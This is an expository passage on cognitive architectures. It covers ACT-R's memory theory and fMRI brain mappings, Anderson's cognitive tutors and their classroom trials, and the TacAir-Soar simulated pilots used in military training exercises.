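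The algebra model learns in both ways. It acquires new procedures for solving equations and retrieves arithmetic and algebraic facts faster with use. Over the five days, the children got faster until they solved two-step equations about as quickly as they had first solved one-step equations, and the model improved at the same rate. Anderson's group had an educational interest in this result because it had also built tutoring software for schools based on ACT-R's theory of skill.

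### Memory tuned to the environment

Anderson gave two reasons for treating a theory of the mind as part of a larger science, the first of which links psychology to statistics. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) describes how ACT*, a predecessor of ACT-R, specified the mechanisms of memory and reasoning directly. In 1990 Anderson took a different approach, which he called rational analysis, and asked what problem a mental ability solves, what the environment is like, and what the best solution would be. If evolution has adapted people to their environment, their behaviour should come close to that solution.

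Memory must have the right fact ready when it is needed without searching through everything a person knows. It does this best by making facts available in proportion to the chance of needing them. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Lael Schooler (1991) measured that chance in *New York Times* headlines, parents' speech to children, and Anderson's electronic mail. They looked at how often and how recently a word or a correspondent had appeared, and whether it appeared again the next day or in the next utterance. The odds of reappearance rose with frequency and fell with elapsed time along a power curve, much as human recall does. ACT-R's base-level equation expresses this pattern, and ACT-R's designers assumed that a fact's activation tracks the logarithm of the odds that a person will need it.

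This analysis justifies the equation's shape without relying on any one memory experiment. It is also a better defence than a good fit to recall data, because the evidence comes from newspapers and mail, not from the people whose memory the equation describes. But headlines are only a stand-in for the environment in which human memory evolved. The analysis also specifies what a good memory should deliver but not how a brain would compute it, so a quite different mechanism could produce the same curve.

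### From buffers to a brain signal

The second justification concerns the mechanism itself, since behaviour alone often cannot reveal whether a model goes through the right steps. *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition* (Borst, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a multitasking model that makes 20 responses in a trial. One could rearrange or replace its hidden steps and still get the same responses at the same times. So from 2003 Anderson's group linked each module to a small region of the brain. A model must then predict when each region will be active as well as what the person will do. This departs from the Soar group's decision to theorise above the level of neurons, although ACT-R still represents knowledge as symbols and rules.

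The 2008 review concentrates on four modules that ACT-R uses in nearly every task:

| Module | Region | What should raise its activity |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Lateral inferior prefrontal cortex | Longer searches of memory |
| Imaginal | Posterior parietal cortex | More changes to the mental picture of the problem |
| Goal | Anterior cingulate cortex | More changes of control state |
| Procedural | Caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia | More rules acting |

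The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain. In ACT-R's account, they receive signals from the areas that correspond to the buffers, recognise a pattern, select among competing rules and send the result back to the cortex through the thalamus. Each loop is one 50-millisecond cycle.

The signal that fMRI picks up is much slower than that. After a brief burst of activity, the response in the blood rises, peaks some four or five seconds later and dies away. Anderson and colleagues describe it with the function

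H(t) = m·(t/s)^a·e^(−t/s)

where *m* sets the height, *s* the time scale and *a* the shape. With the values from one experiment, a = 7 and s = 0.63 seconds, the peak comes after a × s = 4.4 seconds. To predict the signal in a region, the researchers run the model and record D(x), the probability that the module is busy at time *x*. They then treat each moment of activity as the start of its own slow wave and add the waves together:

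B(t) = ∫₀ᵗ D(x)·H(t − x) dx

The constants *m*, *s* and *a* must be estimated for each region, but two kinds of prediction do not depend on them. If one condition keeps a module busy for twice as long as another, the area under its curve should be twice as large. If the module starts later, the peak should come later.

An earlier study by Qin and others shows the method in detail. Eight people learned an artificial algebra with made-up symbols over five days and solved problems in their heads that required zero, one or two transformations. In the ACT-R model, each change to the mental picture of the problem takes 200 milliseconds, however practised the person is. Each retrieval takes 650 milliseconds on Day 1 and 334 on Day 5, because the facts have gained activation. Multiplying these times by the number of operations gives the total time for which each module should be busy:

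| Transformations | Imaginal, both days | Retrieval, Day 1 | Retrieval, Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| 1 | 1.6 s | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| 2 | 2.0 s | 3.3 s | 1.7 s |

The scans followed this pattern. The parietal region responded even when there was nothing to transform, since people still had to take in the problem, and its response grew with difficulty but barely changed with practice. The prefrontal region stayed flat in the easiest condition, rose steeply with difficulty and became less active by Day 5. A third region, which controls the right hand, produced the same response every time but later on harder problems, as expected if people made the same key presses after a longer delay.

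In the statistical test of fit, higher values mean a worse match, and a value above about 89 would have been a significant mismatch. The values were 73 for the prefrontal region, 74 for the hand region and 87 for the parietal region. None differed significantly from the prediction, but the parietal region came close, and with eight participants the test could easily have missed a moderate error.

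In the children, all four central regions responded more to harder equations. The prefrontal region again showed almost no response when there was nothing to retrieve. The anterior cingulate showed almost no effect of practice, which the model predicts because practice made the children faster without changing the order of their steps. Anderson also tested other pairings of modules with regions. The original pairing fit best, and this conclusion did not depend on the estimated constants. Unexpectedly, practice reduced the parietal response in the children, though it had not done so in adults. The researchers suggested that adolescents' brains change more as they learn.

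### What a good fit proves

Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000) that psychologists put far too much trust in results of this kind. They said that a close match between theory and data is poor evidence unless one also knows three things. The first is what results the theory could not have fitted, because a theory with enough adjustable constants may fit almost anything. The second is how precise the data are, since imprecise data rule out little. The third is whether other outcomes were plausible, since correctly predicting that harder problems take longer does little to support a theory.

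Anderson and colleagues replied that estimating constants does not let a model fit every pattern, but that the best answer to the critics would be to stop estimating them. They also conceded that a model's structure is itself a kind of adjustable constant, which makes the criticism harder to answer. In the artificial algebra study, for instance, the predicted curves depend on the assumption that one transformation takes two retrievals and two transformations take five.

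They tried to address both problems with a model of a naval radar task. Sixteen people learned to identify aircraft on a simulated screen, and over two days they went from identifying about 12 of the 32 identifiable aircraft in a six-minute session to about 30. The researchers gave the model the same instructions as the participants, translated into a stilted form of English that it could process, rather than writing rules for the task. The model followed the instructions step by step from declarative memory until production compilation had turned them into rules. The researchers took most of the constants from earlier work and estimated only two, the retrieval threshold and the time needed to understand a word on the screen.

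The model's improvement closely matched the participants', both overall and in each part of the task. At first the model took 1.7 seconds between the last two key presses, because it recalled the instruction, failed to remember where the "save" option was, and then had to look for it. By the end it took 0.3 seconds, the minimum for moving the fingers. The model also looked at the relevant parts of the screen in about the same proportions as people did. However, the researchers left out of this comparison the 51% of participants' eye movements that went to places with no useful information, where the model never looked.

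This answers the charge of flexibility well, but the other criticisms less well. Roberts and Pashler wanted to know which results a theory forbids, and estimating two constants does not settle that. The algebra study does better on this point in some respects. A strong prefrontal response to equations with nothing to retrieve would have counted against the model, as would a large effect of practice in the anterior cingulate, and common sense would not have ruled out either result. The drop in the children's parietal response is less favourable to the model, because the adult model gave reason to expect no change and the explanation came afterwards.

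### One module, one region

A separate objection is that the brain may not divide its work the way ACT-R does. Some researchers thought that the prefrontal region is active when people have to select among competing memories, and not when they retrieve one. Anderson and colleagues answer that ACT-R does not distinguish the two, because a harder selection takes longer and the region has to hold the retrieval cue for that time. This may be right, but it also makes it hard to choose between the two accounts using the existing findings. Anderson and colleagues have a better answer to the theory that the anterior cingulate detects errors or conflicts between responses. In their experiments it became more active on harder problems before the person had made any response, and on trials without errors.

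According to Borst and colleagues, a region is always active when its module is, which makes it a good indicator of the module's activity, but other regions may be active too. The designers do not make the stronger claim that each module has a region to itself. Their position is easier to defend, but it limits what a scan can show. If the prefrontal region also does other work, activity there is consistent with a retrieval but does not prove that one took place.

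Another weakness of the early mapping was that it rested on the researchers' own reading of the literature. The mapping also changed: the 2004 account placed the goal buffer in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and the 2008 review placed the goal module in the anterior cingulate. Partly because of imaging results, the group had separated the goal and imaginal modules, which earlier versions had combined. The group sees this as revising the theory in response to data, but it could also be a sign that the mapping was loose enough to accommodate what the scans showed.

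Borst and colleagues tried to remove personal judgement from the mapping of modules to brain regions. They searched data from five earlier experiments for the places in the brain where activity best followed each module of an ACT-R model. The region for declarative memory ended up about 9 millimetres from the old one. The region for the imaginal module, which they call the problem state, moved by about 22 millimetres, and the visual region moved by about 41, to a different part of the brain. The new mapping did at least as well as the old one when they tested both on two new sets of data. This supports the link between retrieval and the prefrontal cortex in particular. But the method assumes that the ACT-R models are roughly correct, and memory and the problem state correlated with overlapping areas until the researchers looked for places that separated them. The new mapping also covered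 only five modules, leaving out the goal and procedural modules.

The procedural module has been the hardest to match to brain activity. In the artificial algebra study, the caudate nucleus responded on Day 1 but not on Day 5, and its activity did not clearly differ between easy and hard problems. ACT-R gave no reason to expect this, since rules act at much the same rate all the time. In the children's study, the number of rules predicted the caudate's activity quite well, but the other regions behaved so similarly that this is weak support. In longer tasks, the caudate had bursts of activity at the boundaries between parts of the task, which the number of rules did not predict. Most other research connects the caudate with learning from reward. The 2008 review lists these as open problems and mentions one promising alternative, basing the prediction on how much information the rules pass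 on.

The idea that all information has to pass through the basal ganglia is harder to defend. Anderson and colleagues themselves called it "simply false" in their 2004 account, because areas of the cortex also connect directly with each other. If information can take those routes, some responses may bypass production rules, and the one-rule limit would not apply to them. Anderson and colleagues accept that ACT-R may need such connections, but argue that the central route is still necessary for behaviour that combines several kinds of information. This is a retreat from the claim that rules coordinate everything, since they would now coordinate only the harder cases. In later work on the Common Model of Cognition, researchers compared the wider layout of modules with connectivity across the whole brain.

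Anderson's group has also found brain activity that the four central modules do not explain. In *Brain Networks Supporting Execution of Mathematical Skills* (2012), Wintermute, Betts and colleagues gave students algebra-like problems, some of which they knew how to solve and others that required them to adapt the method. One network, which included ACT-R's prefrontal and parietal regions, responded about equally to both. A second, including the angular gyrus and the front of the prefrontal cortex, was much more active for the unfamiliar problems, especially while students reflected on a solution afterwards. The model of the children's algebra describes how someone gets faster at a method they have been taught. Working out how to change the method seems to involve additional processes, and Laird notes that ACT-R researchers have done relatively little on this kind of reasoning about one's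 own thinking.

More recently the group has used scans to discover the steps of a task as well as to check the steps in a model. This is difficult because the fMRI signal is slow and people spend different lengths of time on each step, so averaging over trials blurs the steps together. Anderson, Aryn Pyke and Jon Fincham (2016), in *Hidden Stages of Cognition Revealed in Patterns of Brain Activation*, used a statistical method that estimates when each stage begins and ends on a single trial. They found four stages in mathematical problem solving, which they identified as encoding, planning, solving and responding. Planning took longer when the method was less obvious, solving when there were more calculations, and responding when the answer was harder to enter.

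## Cognitive tutors: ACT-R's theory of skill in schools

Anderson's group started building tutoring software ten years before ACT-R appeared, to test the earlier theory, ACT\*. According to ACT\*, a skill such as proving theorems consists of many separate production rules. If so, a program containing those rules should be able to teach the skill by steering students towards the steps the rules specify. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, recall that they wanted mainly to learn how people acquire skills, and only secondarily to produce something useful for classrooms.

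In 1983 they began work on tutors for geometry proofs and LISP, a programming language then common in artificial intelligence. The theory already existed as a running program, GRAPES. *ACT-R* (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, 2019) describes its model of goal-directed thinking as the basis for the tutors. An algebra tutor followed later in the decade.

In ACT\*, as in ACT-R, people can get facts from a book but turn them into production rules only by using them. This suggested that a lesson should contain a short explanation and a lot of guided practice. The tutors supply the practice and leave most of the explaining to a teacher or a text.

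### Model tracing

Each tutor contains rules that can solve the same problems as the student, by any route the student might reasonably take. The program compares each of the student's steps with the steps these rules would produce, a method the group calls model tracing.

*Intelligent Tutoring Goes To School in the Big City* (Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) describes an algebra tutor called PAT. In one problem, a company rents trucks for $585 plus 13 cents a mile, and the student has to work out how far $1,000 will go. When the student selects the cell for miles driven in an on-screen table and types a number, PAT treats the cell as the student's current goal, finds the rules that apply to it and works out the entry those rules produce, here about 3,192. PAT accepts a matching entry without comment and marks any other as an error.

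PAT also contains "buggy" rules, which reproduce common mistakes such as putting the right number in the next column or swapping the *x* and *y* coordinates of a point. When a student's error matches one of these rules, the tutor displays a message explaining what went wrong. When a student asks for a hint, the tutor finds a rule that would apply next and gives general advice based on it. If the student keeps asking, the tutor gives enough detail to complete the step.

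Working out a student's reasoning from what they type is hard, because the number of possible interpretations multiplies with every step. The early tutors limited the interpretations by not letting a student continue from an unrecognised step, and by displaying a menu when a step was ambiguous. Later tutors let students carry on after an error. A tutor could reject a good solution that its designers hadn't thought of, but this seems to have been uncommon. In versions of the LISP tutor that let students finish unrecognised programs, only about 5% of those programs worked.

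### Knowledge tracing

Model tracing follows a student through one problem. To choose the next problem, the tutor also needs an estimate of which rules the student has learned. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, set out the method, called knowledge tracing. It treats each rule as either learned or unlearned and uses four probabilities:

- L, the probability that the student has already learned the rule;
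- T, the probability of learning it at each opportunity to use it;
- G, the probability of guessing the right step without knowing the rule;
- S, the probability of slipping and getting the step wrong despite knowing it.

After each step, the tutor first uses Bayes' theorem to revise L in the light of what the student did. If the step was correct, the revised value is

L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

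and if it was wrong,

L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The tutor then allows for the chance that the student learned the rule during the step:

L_new = L′ + (1 − L′)T

For a rule with L = 0.4, T = 0.2, G = 0.2 and S = 0.1, a correct step gives L′ = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the allowance for learning raises this to 0.80. A second correct step brings the estimate to about 0.96. The tutors count a rule as mastered at 0.95, so this student can stop practising it. If the first step had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 0.26, and the student would have needed three correct steps in a row to reach mastery.

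In *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, Corbett and Anderson (1992) checked these estimates on 25 students learning LISP. The students did 40 required exercises, and the tutor then assigned each of them 1 to 49 more, as needed. Across 203 steps, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.71. The correlation was 0.47 for an earlier version that used the same four values for every rule.

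The method did less well at deciding when students were ready to move on. Students who needed more exercises to reach mastery did worse on the test (a correlation of −0.44), which should not have happened if everyone had reached the same level. Corbett and Anderson suspected that the tutor underestimated fast learners and overestimated slow ones because it used the same probabilities for all of them. Later versions adjusted the values for each student. They also considered that some students might be learning different rules from those in the model. Early exercises used simple lists, for example, which students could handle with an everyday idea of a list that didn't work for later exercises.

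### How much of this is ACT-R

The tutors take from ACT-R the distinction between facts and procedures, the idea that a skill is a set of independent rules, and the claim that people learn those rules by using them. They generally leave out the rest of the architecture, including its buffers, activation equations and module timings. Corbett and colleagues describe the model inside a tutor as an expert system, which makes it more like R1 than the ACT-R model of children solving equations. A tutor is also not an integrated agent, because it responds to a student's steps and has no task of its own to carry out in the world.

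Knowledge tracing adapts a statistical scheme that Atkinson published in 1972. It assumes that students learn a rule all at once and never forget it, whereas in ACT-R knowledge gains strength gradually and memories fade.

The tutors' best evidence for ACT-R is in their records of individual steps. Different rules can produce the same LISP command in different contexts. Anderson and colleagues found that students' speed and accuracy depended on how often they had used the particular rule, not just on how often they had typed the command. They found the same in geometry, where several rules can use one theorem. This supports the claim that people learn skills in units about the size of a production rule.

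The tutors provided less evidence about how people acquire the rules. According to ACT\*, people build a new rule from a record of their own problem solving, which implied that a tutor should correct errors immediately. By 1993 this had changed. According to ACT-R, people learn from the finished solution, so a delay shouldn't matter. The group compared four versions of the LISP tutor. Students scored 55% on later tests if the tutor corrected each error at once, 55% if it flagged errors but let them continue, and 58% if it gave feedback only on request. Those who could find out only whether a program was correct scored 43%, took about three times as long as the immediate-feedback group and left a quarter of the exercises unsolved.

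This result fits ACT-R better than ACT\*. The group still favoured immediate feedback because it saved time. But if both theories can explain the same tutor's success, that success can't be strong evidence for either.

### Early results in classrooms

In a short LISP course in 1984, students who used the tutor finished the exercises 30% faster than students without it and scored 43% higher on a test. In 1986–87, high-school geometry students who each had the tutor to themselves scored about 14 points higher on an 80-point test of proofs than classes taught by the same teacher without it, a difference of more than one standard deviation. Students who shared a computer scored only 4 points higher, which could have been due to chance.

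The algebra tutor made no difference in 1987–88. It displayed each calculation as a set of linked boxes, and Anderson and colleagues think students couldn't see how to apply this to equations written line by line on paper. The group had been writing the production rules before designing the screen. After this failure they reversed the order, reasoning that students learn to solve problems in a particular interface. They also acknowledged that their tutors had produced classroom gains only when the teacher had spent a lot of time on the project. A later geometry tutor showed the same pattern. Students of the project's own teacher averaged just over five correct proofs out of eight with the tutor, while another teacher's students averaged just over three, whether or not they used it.

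PAT came out of a closer collaboration with Pittsburgh's schools, whose teachers wrote a new algebra course based on everyday situations. In 1993–94, 470 students took the course and used PAT in about 25 of their 180 class periods. Koedinger and colleagues reported that these students had higher average scores than 120 students in traditional classes, whose grades had been slightly better the year before. The differences were 0.3 standard deviations on each of two standardised tests (though one difference could have been due to chance), 0.7 on a test of realistic problems and 1.2 on a test of translating between words, graphs and equations. They cite an estimate by Benjamin Bloom that individual human tutors raise scores by 2 standard deviations.

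The researchers did not assign classes at random, and they tested the course and the software together, as they acknowledge, so the gains can't be attributed to the software alone. They also wrote the two tests that showed the largest gains. On the translation test, PAT's students scored 37%, compared with 15% in the ordinary comparison classes and 12% among students in a selective academic track. Presumably the traditional courses taught little of what this test measured. The 0.3 gain on standardised tests better indicates how much more algebra PAT's students learned.

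### The RAND trial

By 1999–2000 about 150 schools in 14 states were using the group's mathematics courses, and Carnegie Learning, a Pittsburgh company, developed them into a commercial curriculum called Cognitive Tutor. Students typically spent three lessons a week on classroom work with a textbook and two on the software.

John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published the largest test of the algebra course in 2014. It covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states. The researchers matched similar schools and randomly assigned them to adopt the course or keep their existing one. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second.

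In the first year, high schools using Cognitive Tutor did no better than those without it, with an effect size of −0.06. In the second year, the effect size was +0.21. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* equates this to moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Middle schools showed a similar second-year gain, but they had fewer students, so the gain could have been due to chance.

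One explanation is that teachers got better at using the course, since the students were different each year. Anderson's group had already noticed that teachers needed about a year to become comfortable with a tutor. But the software's records complicate this explanation. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, examined logs from 18 of the high schools and found that students used the software for a median of 24 hours in the second year, down from 33 in the first. More schools changed the order of topics. Students mastered about 81% of the sections they worked on, down from 85%, and teachers more often moved them on before they had finished.

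So the course worked better when schools followed the tutor's plan less closely. Mastery still seems to matter, because the same analysis suggests that teachers probably reduced students' learning by moving them on early. Teachers may have become better at choosing topics, or the textbook lessons may have improved. The trial compared whole courses, so it cannot separate these explanations and is a poor test of model tracing or ACT-R.

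### Trials that found no benefit, or harm

The What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), a US Department of Education review, found only seven studies that met its standards. Its reanalysis of the Pittsburgh data lowered the estimated effect on the translation test from 1.2 to 0.71.

| Study | How researchers formed the groups | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
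| Pittsburgh, algebra, 1993–94 | Matched classes | +0.49 | Yes |
| Oklahoma, algebra, 2000–01 | Randomised classes | +0.38 | No |
| Miami, algebra course, general maths test, 2000–01 | Comparison classes in the same schools | +0.05 | No |
| Maui, algebra, 2005–06 | Randomised classes | −0.18 | No |
| High-poverty schools, algebra, published 2009 | Randomised teachers | −0.23 | No |
| RAND high schools, algebra | Randomised schools | −0.06, then +0.21 | No |
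| Baltimore County, geometry, 2005–08 | Randomised students and classes | −0.19 | Yes |

RAND's researchers reported the second-year gain as significant (p = 0.04), but the reviewers applied a stricter threshold because the trial included two comparisons. Across the five studies with an algebra test, the average effect was 0.11.

The Baltimore result is hard to dismiss. Each teacher taught one class with Cognitive Tutor and one without, so weaker teachers can't explain the difference. The test also probably matched the course, because Carnegie Learning itself judged that the course thoroughly covered 80% of the multiple-choice questions. However, many students dropped out of the study, and the teachers had only a few days' training.

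Anderson's group had doubts about effect sizes long before these trials, because an effect size depends on how much the students vary and how the test is written. The group preferred to measure how long students took to reach a fixed standard, and the LISP tutor cut that time by about two-thirds. School trials usually hold time constant, so they could miss such a gain. But a school that buys the course wants its students to know more algebra by the end of the year, and the evidence on whether the course achieves this is mixed.

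Carnegie Learning's *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* (2023) describes the company's current courses as textbooks combined with AI-powered software, and still cites the RAND trial as evidence for them. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026) lists later government reviews of that trial, which reached conflicting conclusions. A December 2025 review rejects the study because the groups did not meet its requirement for comparability. Reviews from May 2026 accept the design without reservations but count neither year's effect as statistically significant.

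## TacAir-Soar: simulated pilots in a military exercise

In 1997 the US military ran a large simulated battle, the Synthetic Theater of War, for 48 continuous hours. A Soar program called TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999, *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*). Unlike a cognitive tutor, TacAir-Soar is an integrated agent, one running system that combines perception, memory, decision and action.

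DARPA had been developing networked battle simulations since 1983, and an early one connected as many as 1,000 tanks and other units. The planners wanted about 50,000 units for 1997 but could use at most about 1,000 human participants, so computers had to control the rest. The existing programs could carry out simple manoeuvres but needed a person to manage anything complicated, and training that person took about six months. To defend a hill, for example, a unit has to know where an attack might come from, how to cover its neighbours and what to hide behind, and the programs had no such knowledge.

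Researchers at Michigan, the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon began work on TacAir-Soar in 1992. Trainees who recognise an automated opponent can exploit its known weaknesses, so the team's ideal was a simulated pilot that nobody could tell from a person. In practice, they aimed for behaviour realistic enough that everyone else in the simulation would have to respond to it as they would to a human pilot.

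### One intercept

An interface gave TacAir-Soar numbers and symbols for the information a pilot would get from the cockpit, so the agent received "10,000 feet" rather than a picture of an altimeter. It had 50 inputs about its own aircraft and up to 13 more for each aircraft it could see or detect on radar. It could issue 26 types of command, such as a new heading, a radar setting or a missile launch, and didn't have to move a control stick.

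In the developers' example, two American F-14s defend an airfield against two MiG-29s, and TacAir-Soar flies all four. Each pilot starts with a briefing that specifies its mission, its role as leader or wingman, and its missiles. The briefing also sets out rules of engagement, which might require a pilot to identify an aircraft as an enemy before firing, and commit criteria, which determine the enemies a pilot should intercept.

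The F-14s have longer-range radar and detect the MiGs first. The leader identifies them as enemies and finds that they are heading for the airfield, which meets the commit criteria, so it selects an operator for intercepting them. No rule can carry out an interception in one step, so Soar works down through a series of substates to an operator that rules can apply directly:

```
execute the mission
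  intercept the enemy aircraft
    use a missile
      get into firing position
        gain lateral separation
          turn  ->  new heading command
```

Lateral separation is the distance between the pilot and the opponent's line of flight. A separation of about 10 kilometres keeps both opponents on one side and makes it easier to turn back for a second attack. Once the leader has this distance, Soar drops the operator for gaining it, along with the turning operator beneath it, and selects one for maintaining it. If a MiG turns, the leader turns too. A detailed flight plan would be out of date as soon as the opponent moved, so the leader commits only to an outline, such as passing on the enemy's right, and can abandon that as well.

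The leader must also decide who attacks which MiG. It divides them by range and radios this to its wingman, which then targets the farther one. The agents' messages came from more than 70 templates, which the developers based on what real pilots say. The leader doesn't announce ordinary turns, because the wingman can watch and follow.

The MiG pilots can't detect the leader's missile on radar, so they infer the launch from the leader's manoeuvres, break off their own attack and try to escape. One of them turns at right angles to the F-14's radar beam. The radar detects targets by their movement towards or away from it, so it loses the MiG, and the missile loses its guidance.

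The MiG then continues in a full circle and temporarily loses sight of everyone else. When it comes round, three aircraft appear on its radar, and they might be new arrivals. The simulator tracks which aircraft they are, but the developers withheld this information from the agent because a human pilot wouldn't have it. The agent estimates where the three aircraft it knew about should be by now, and concludes that these are the same ones.

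A controller with a larger radar can direct the fighters to a different mission while they are in the air. If the new mission is to attack in support of ground troops, for example, the agent has to work out the timing, altitude, weapons and method from information about the target, terrain and weather. A new order that ends the intercept also ends the search for a firing position, so the agent doesn't need separate procedures to cancel each step.

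### Scale, speed and workarounds

By early 1995 TacAir-Soar had about 1,700 rules and 200 operators in 24 problem spaces. Laird puts the current count at more than 8,000 rules, and describes TacAir-Soar and its helicopter counterpart, RWA-Soar, as the largest Soar systems ever built. The version in the 1997 exercise came between these two counts. According to Jones and colleagues, it could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions.

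TacAir-Soar had a major trial in November 1994, in an exercise with about 2,000 simulated and real participants at 19 sites in the United States and Europe. It flew on all four days and more than once shot down human pilots in simulators. It also lost aircraft to missile batteries the developers hadn't known about, and human pilots behaved in ways the developers hadn't expected. The developers believed it was the first AI system to take part directly in an operational military exercise.

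Speed was a constant concern because one slow agent could delay the whole simulation. The simulator called on each agent in turn and then updated the battlefield, normally 2 to 15 times a second. The team limited each pilot to one decision per round. They also moved routine calculations, such as the bearing to another aircraft, out of the rules and into faster conventional code, arguing that designers of real fighters do much the same when they have instruments calculate things for the pilot. On a single workstation of the time, four pilots stayed within plausible human thinking times for 94% of a run and always met the simulator's deadlines. With six pilots, these figures fell to 75% and 88%, so larger battles needed more workstations.

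Soar was less suited to pursuing separate goals at once. A pilot may have to position itself for a shot while working out what an opponent is doing, but Soar allowed only one hierarchy of goals at a time. The developers got round this by attaching the second task to the bottom of the first, so that interpreting the opponent's turn was treated as part of making the pilot's own. Whenever something changed higher in the hierarchy, though, Soar deleted the attached task too. The team therefore kept such tasks very short, usually to a single operator, and considered changing the architecture.

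The developers also needed a workaround to give the pilots a memory for events. After a mission, an officer could choose questions from menus to ask a pilot why it had acted as it did. Soar agents can't inspect their own rules, and Soar didn't yet have a separate episodic memory, so the team had to build a record for the agent to consult. The agent kept the order of events in working memory and used chunking to store how the situation had changed. These solutions worked well enough for the pilots to fly, but they weaken the case that the architecture supplied everything the agents needed. Teamwork, planning and reasoning about time also depended on knowledge or techniques that the developers added.

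### Knowledge written by hand

An early description of the project said that the pilots should learn with experience. By 1995 the developers had put this off because they were simulating experts, who could fly routine missions without learning anything new. They expected that learning would be difficult to use effectively, but thought it would eventually be necessary.

Leaving learning out was reasonable for a training system, since an instructor wants the opponent to behave as specified. A simulated pilot evading a missile also has no time for a long look-ahead, so the developers supplied as much expertise as possible, writing enough rules for it to choose an action without one. This left less reasoning for chunking to summarise and made TacAir-Soar depend on its expert rules.

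The first 1,700 rules took the team about two years to write, although that included learning about air combat and building the basic software. New aircraft and missions required more rules. An attack helicopter can hide behind hills and trees, for instance, so its pilot has to reason about terrain in ways that a fighter pilot mostly doesn't. The architecture made it easier to combine new rules with old ones, but people still had to find out what expert pilots knew and write it down. When the developers failed to anticipate something, as with the missile batteries of 1994, the agents had no general way to learn about it from being shot down.

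### Did the pilots reach human level?

Navy personnel liked TacAir-Soar when its developers demonstrated it to current and former pilots and several admirals at Oceana Naval Air Station in Virginia. After one demonstration, the commander of TOPGUN, the Navy's fighter weapons school, said, "I want one now." However, TacAir-Soar was only one of the simulation tools shown that day, and the early fights against expert pilots used few aircraft and restricted the manoeuvres the humans could make. Approval at a demonstration is also weaker evidence than a blind test in which pilots try to tell agents from people.

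The simulation made human-like behaviour easier to achieve. Other participants usually encountered TacAir-Soar as a mark on a radar screen or a short radio message in standard military language, and opposing pilots didn't talk to each other. An agent could therefore pass for human without being able to see, handle an aircraft's controls or hold a conversation. The developers acknowledged this and saw it as an advantage, because they could study decision-making without first solving vision and motor control.

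The 1997 exercise is strong evidence that TacAir-Soar could do a job that people do. The simulated pilots were useful to the people running the exercise, and Jones and colleagues report that by 1999 both Oceana and an Air Force laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, had the system. But the job was to play a pilot in a simulation, so success doesn't show that TacAir-Soar could fly a real aircraft in combat.

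The evidence that TacAir-Soar matched human data is much weaker. Soar assumes a roughly human pace for simple decisions, but the agents had no eyes or hands to slow them down, so they could react faster than people. The developers added delays to some responses and prevented the aircraft from turning so sharply that a human pilot would black out. These measures made the simulation more realistic, but a delay added to imitate people can't count as a prediction about them. Some of the developers later argued that the demands of the task had led them to psychologically plausible mechanisms, but different mechanisms could have produced the same flying.

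TacAir-Soar's range was impressive within military aviation. The same agent could fly different aircraft, work with a partner, take orders and explain its actions afterwards, which is far more than R1-Soar could do. But nothing about the 1997 exercise suggests that the agent could have taken up an unrelated task without another large set of rules.

### Helicopters, teams and games

*Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* describes the project's second phase, which turned to helicopters and built on the fixed-wing system. RWA-Soar, developed from 1995 to 1997, flew helicopters in groups, which made teamwork harder. The fighter pilots had coordinated mainly through shared doctrine and roles assigned before take-off. This works when events stay close to the plan, but gives a group little guidance when one member learns something the others don't know.

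The researchers therefore gave the helicopter agents an explicit model of teamwork that drew on a theory of joint intentions. In this theory, team members commit to a shared goal and to telling one another when they achieve it or find that they can't. A helicopter pilot who discovers that the mission is impossible should tell the others before leaving, because otherwise they may keep waiting. The researchers adapted the theory to conditions in the simulation. Laird traces a more general system, Milind Tambe's STEAM (1997), to this work.

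Agents in these teams also depended on reliable information from sensors and radio links, which can fail. After five years, researchers on the project concluded that agents needed to detect, diagnose and recover from such failures without help. Rules for a normal mission don't cover this, so someone has to write rules for the failures too.

A later Soar system, MOUTBOT (2004), simulated ground combat by controlling individual enemies who defended a building against trainees. Its name comes from MOUT, the military abbreviation for operations in urban terrain. Laird describes it as similar in spirit to TacAir-Soar, but its agents had to reason about the space inside and around a building as well as plan, react and coordinate. ACT-R's modellers also built agents for military training.

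Commercial games offered a cheaper setting for similar research. Laird built a Soar opponent for the shooting game Quake, and in 2001 published a paper on making it anticipate another player's actions. In 2011 his group made an agent for Liar's Dice, in which players bid on dice they can't all see. It used simple models of its opponents and improved through reinforcement learning. The iPhone version, which was available for many years, did not learn. The Soar group also developed agents that learned new tasks, including Rosie, which learned from a human teacher.

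### Soar Technology

Soar Technology, or SoarTech, commercialized several of these ideas. It was founded to bring TacAir-Soar and RWA-Soar into military use. Washington Technology's *Forward Slope acquires AI software integrator* (2023) reports that the company spun off from the University of Michigan's artificial intelligence laboratory in 1998. SoarTech first transferred the technology to the Air Force laboratory in Mesa.

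Forward Slope, a defence software company, bought SoarTech in 2023. By May 2024 SoarTech was a subsidiary of Accelint, a group that also included Forward Slope, according to Halldale's *SoarTech Is Now an Accelint Company* (2024). Accelint and its sister company Vitesse Systems took the joint name Lyntris in May 2026 (Lyntris, 2026). By September, Lyntris shares were trading on the New York Stock Exchange.

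The former company still operates in Ann Arbor. I/ITSEC's *Accelint, Soar Tech Division*, a listing for a 2026 military training fair, advertises AI for training, analysis and experimentation, including large simulated operations. It doesn't mention TacAir-Soar or the Soar architecture, so we can't tell how much of the company's current software uses either just because the business has survived.

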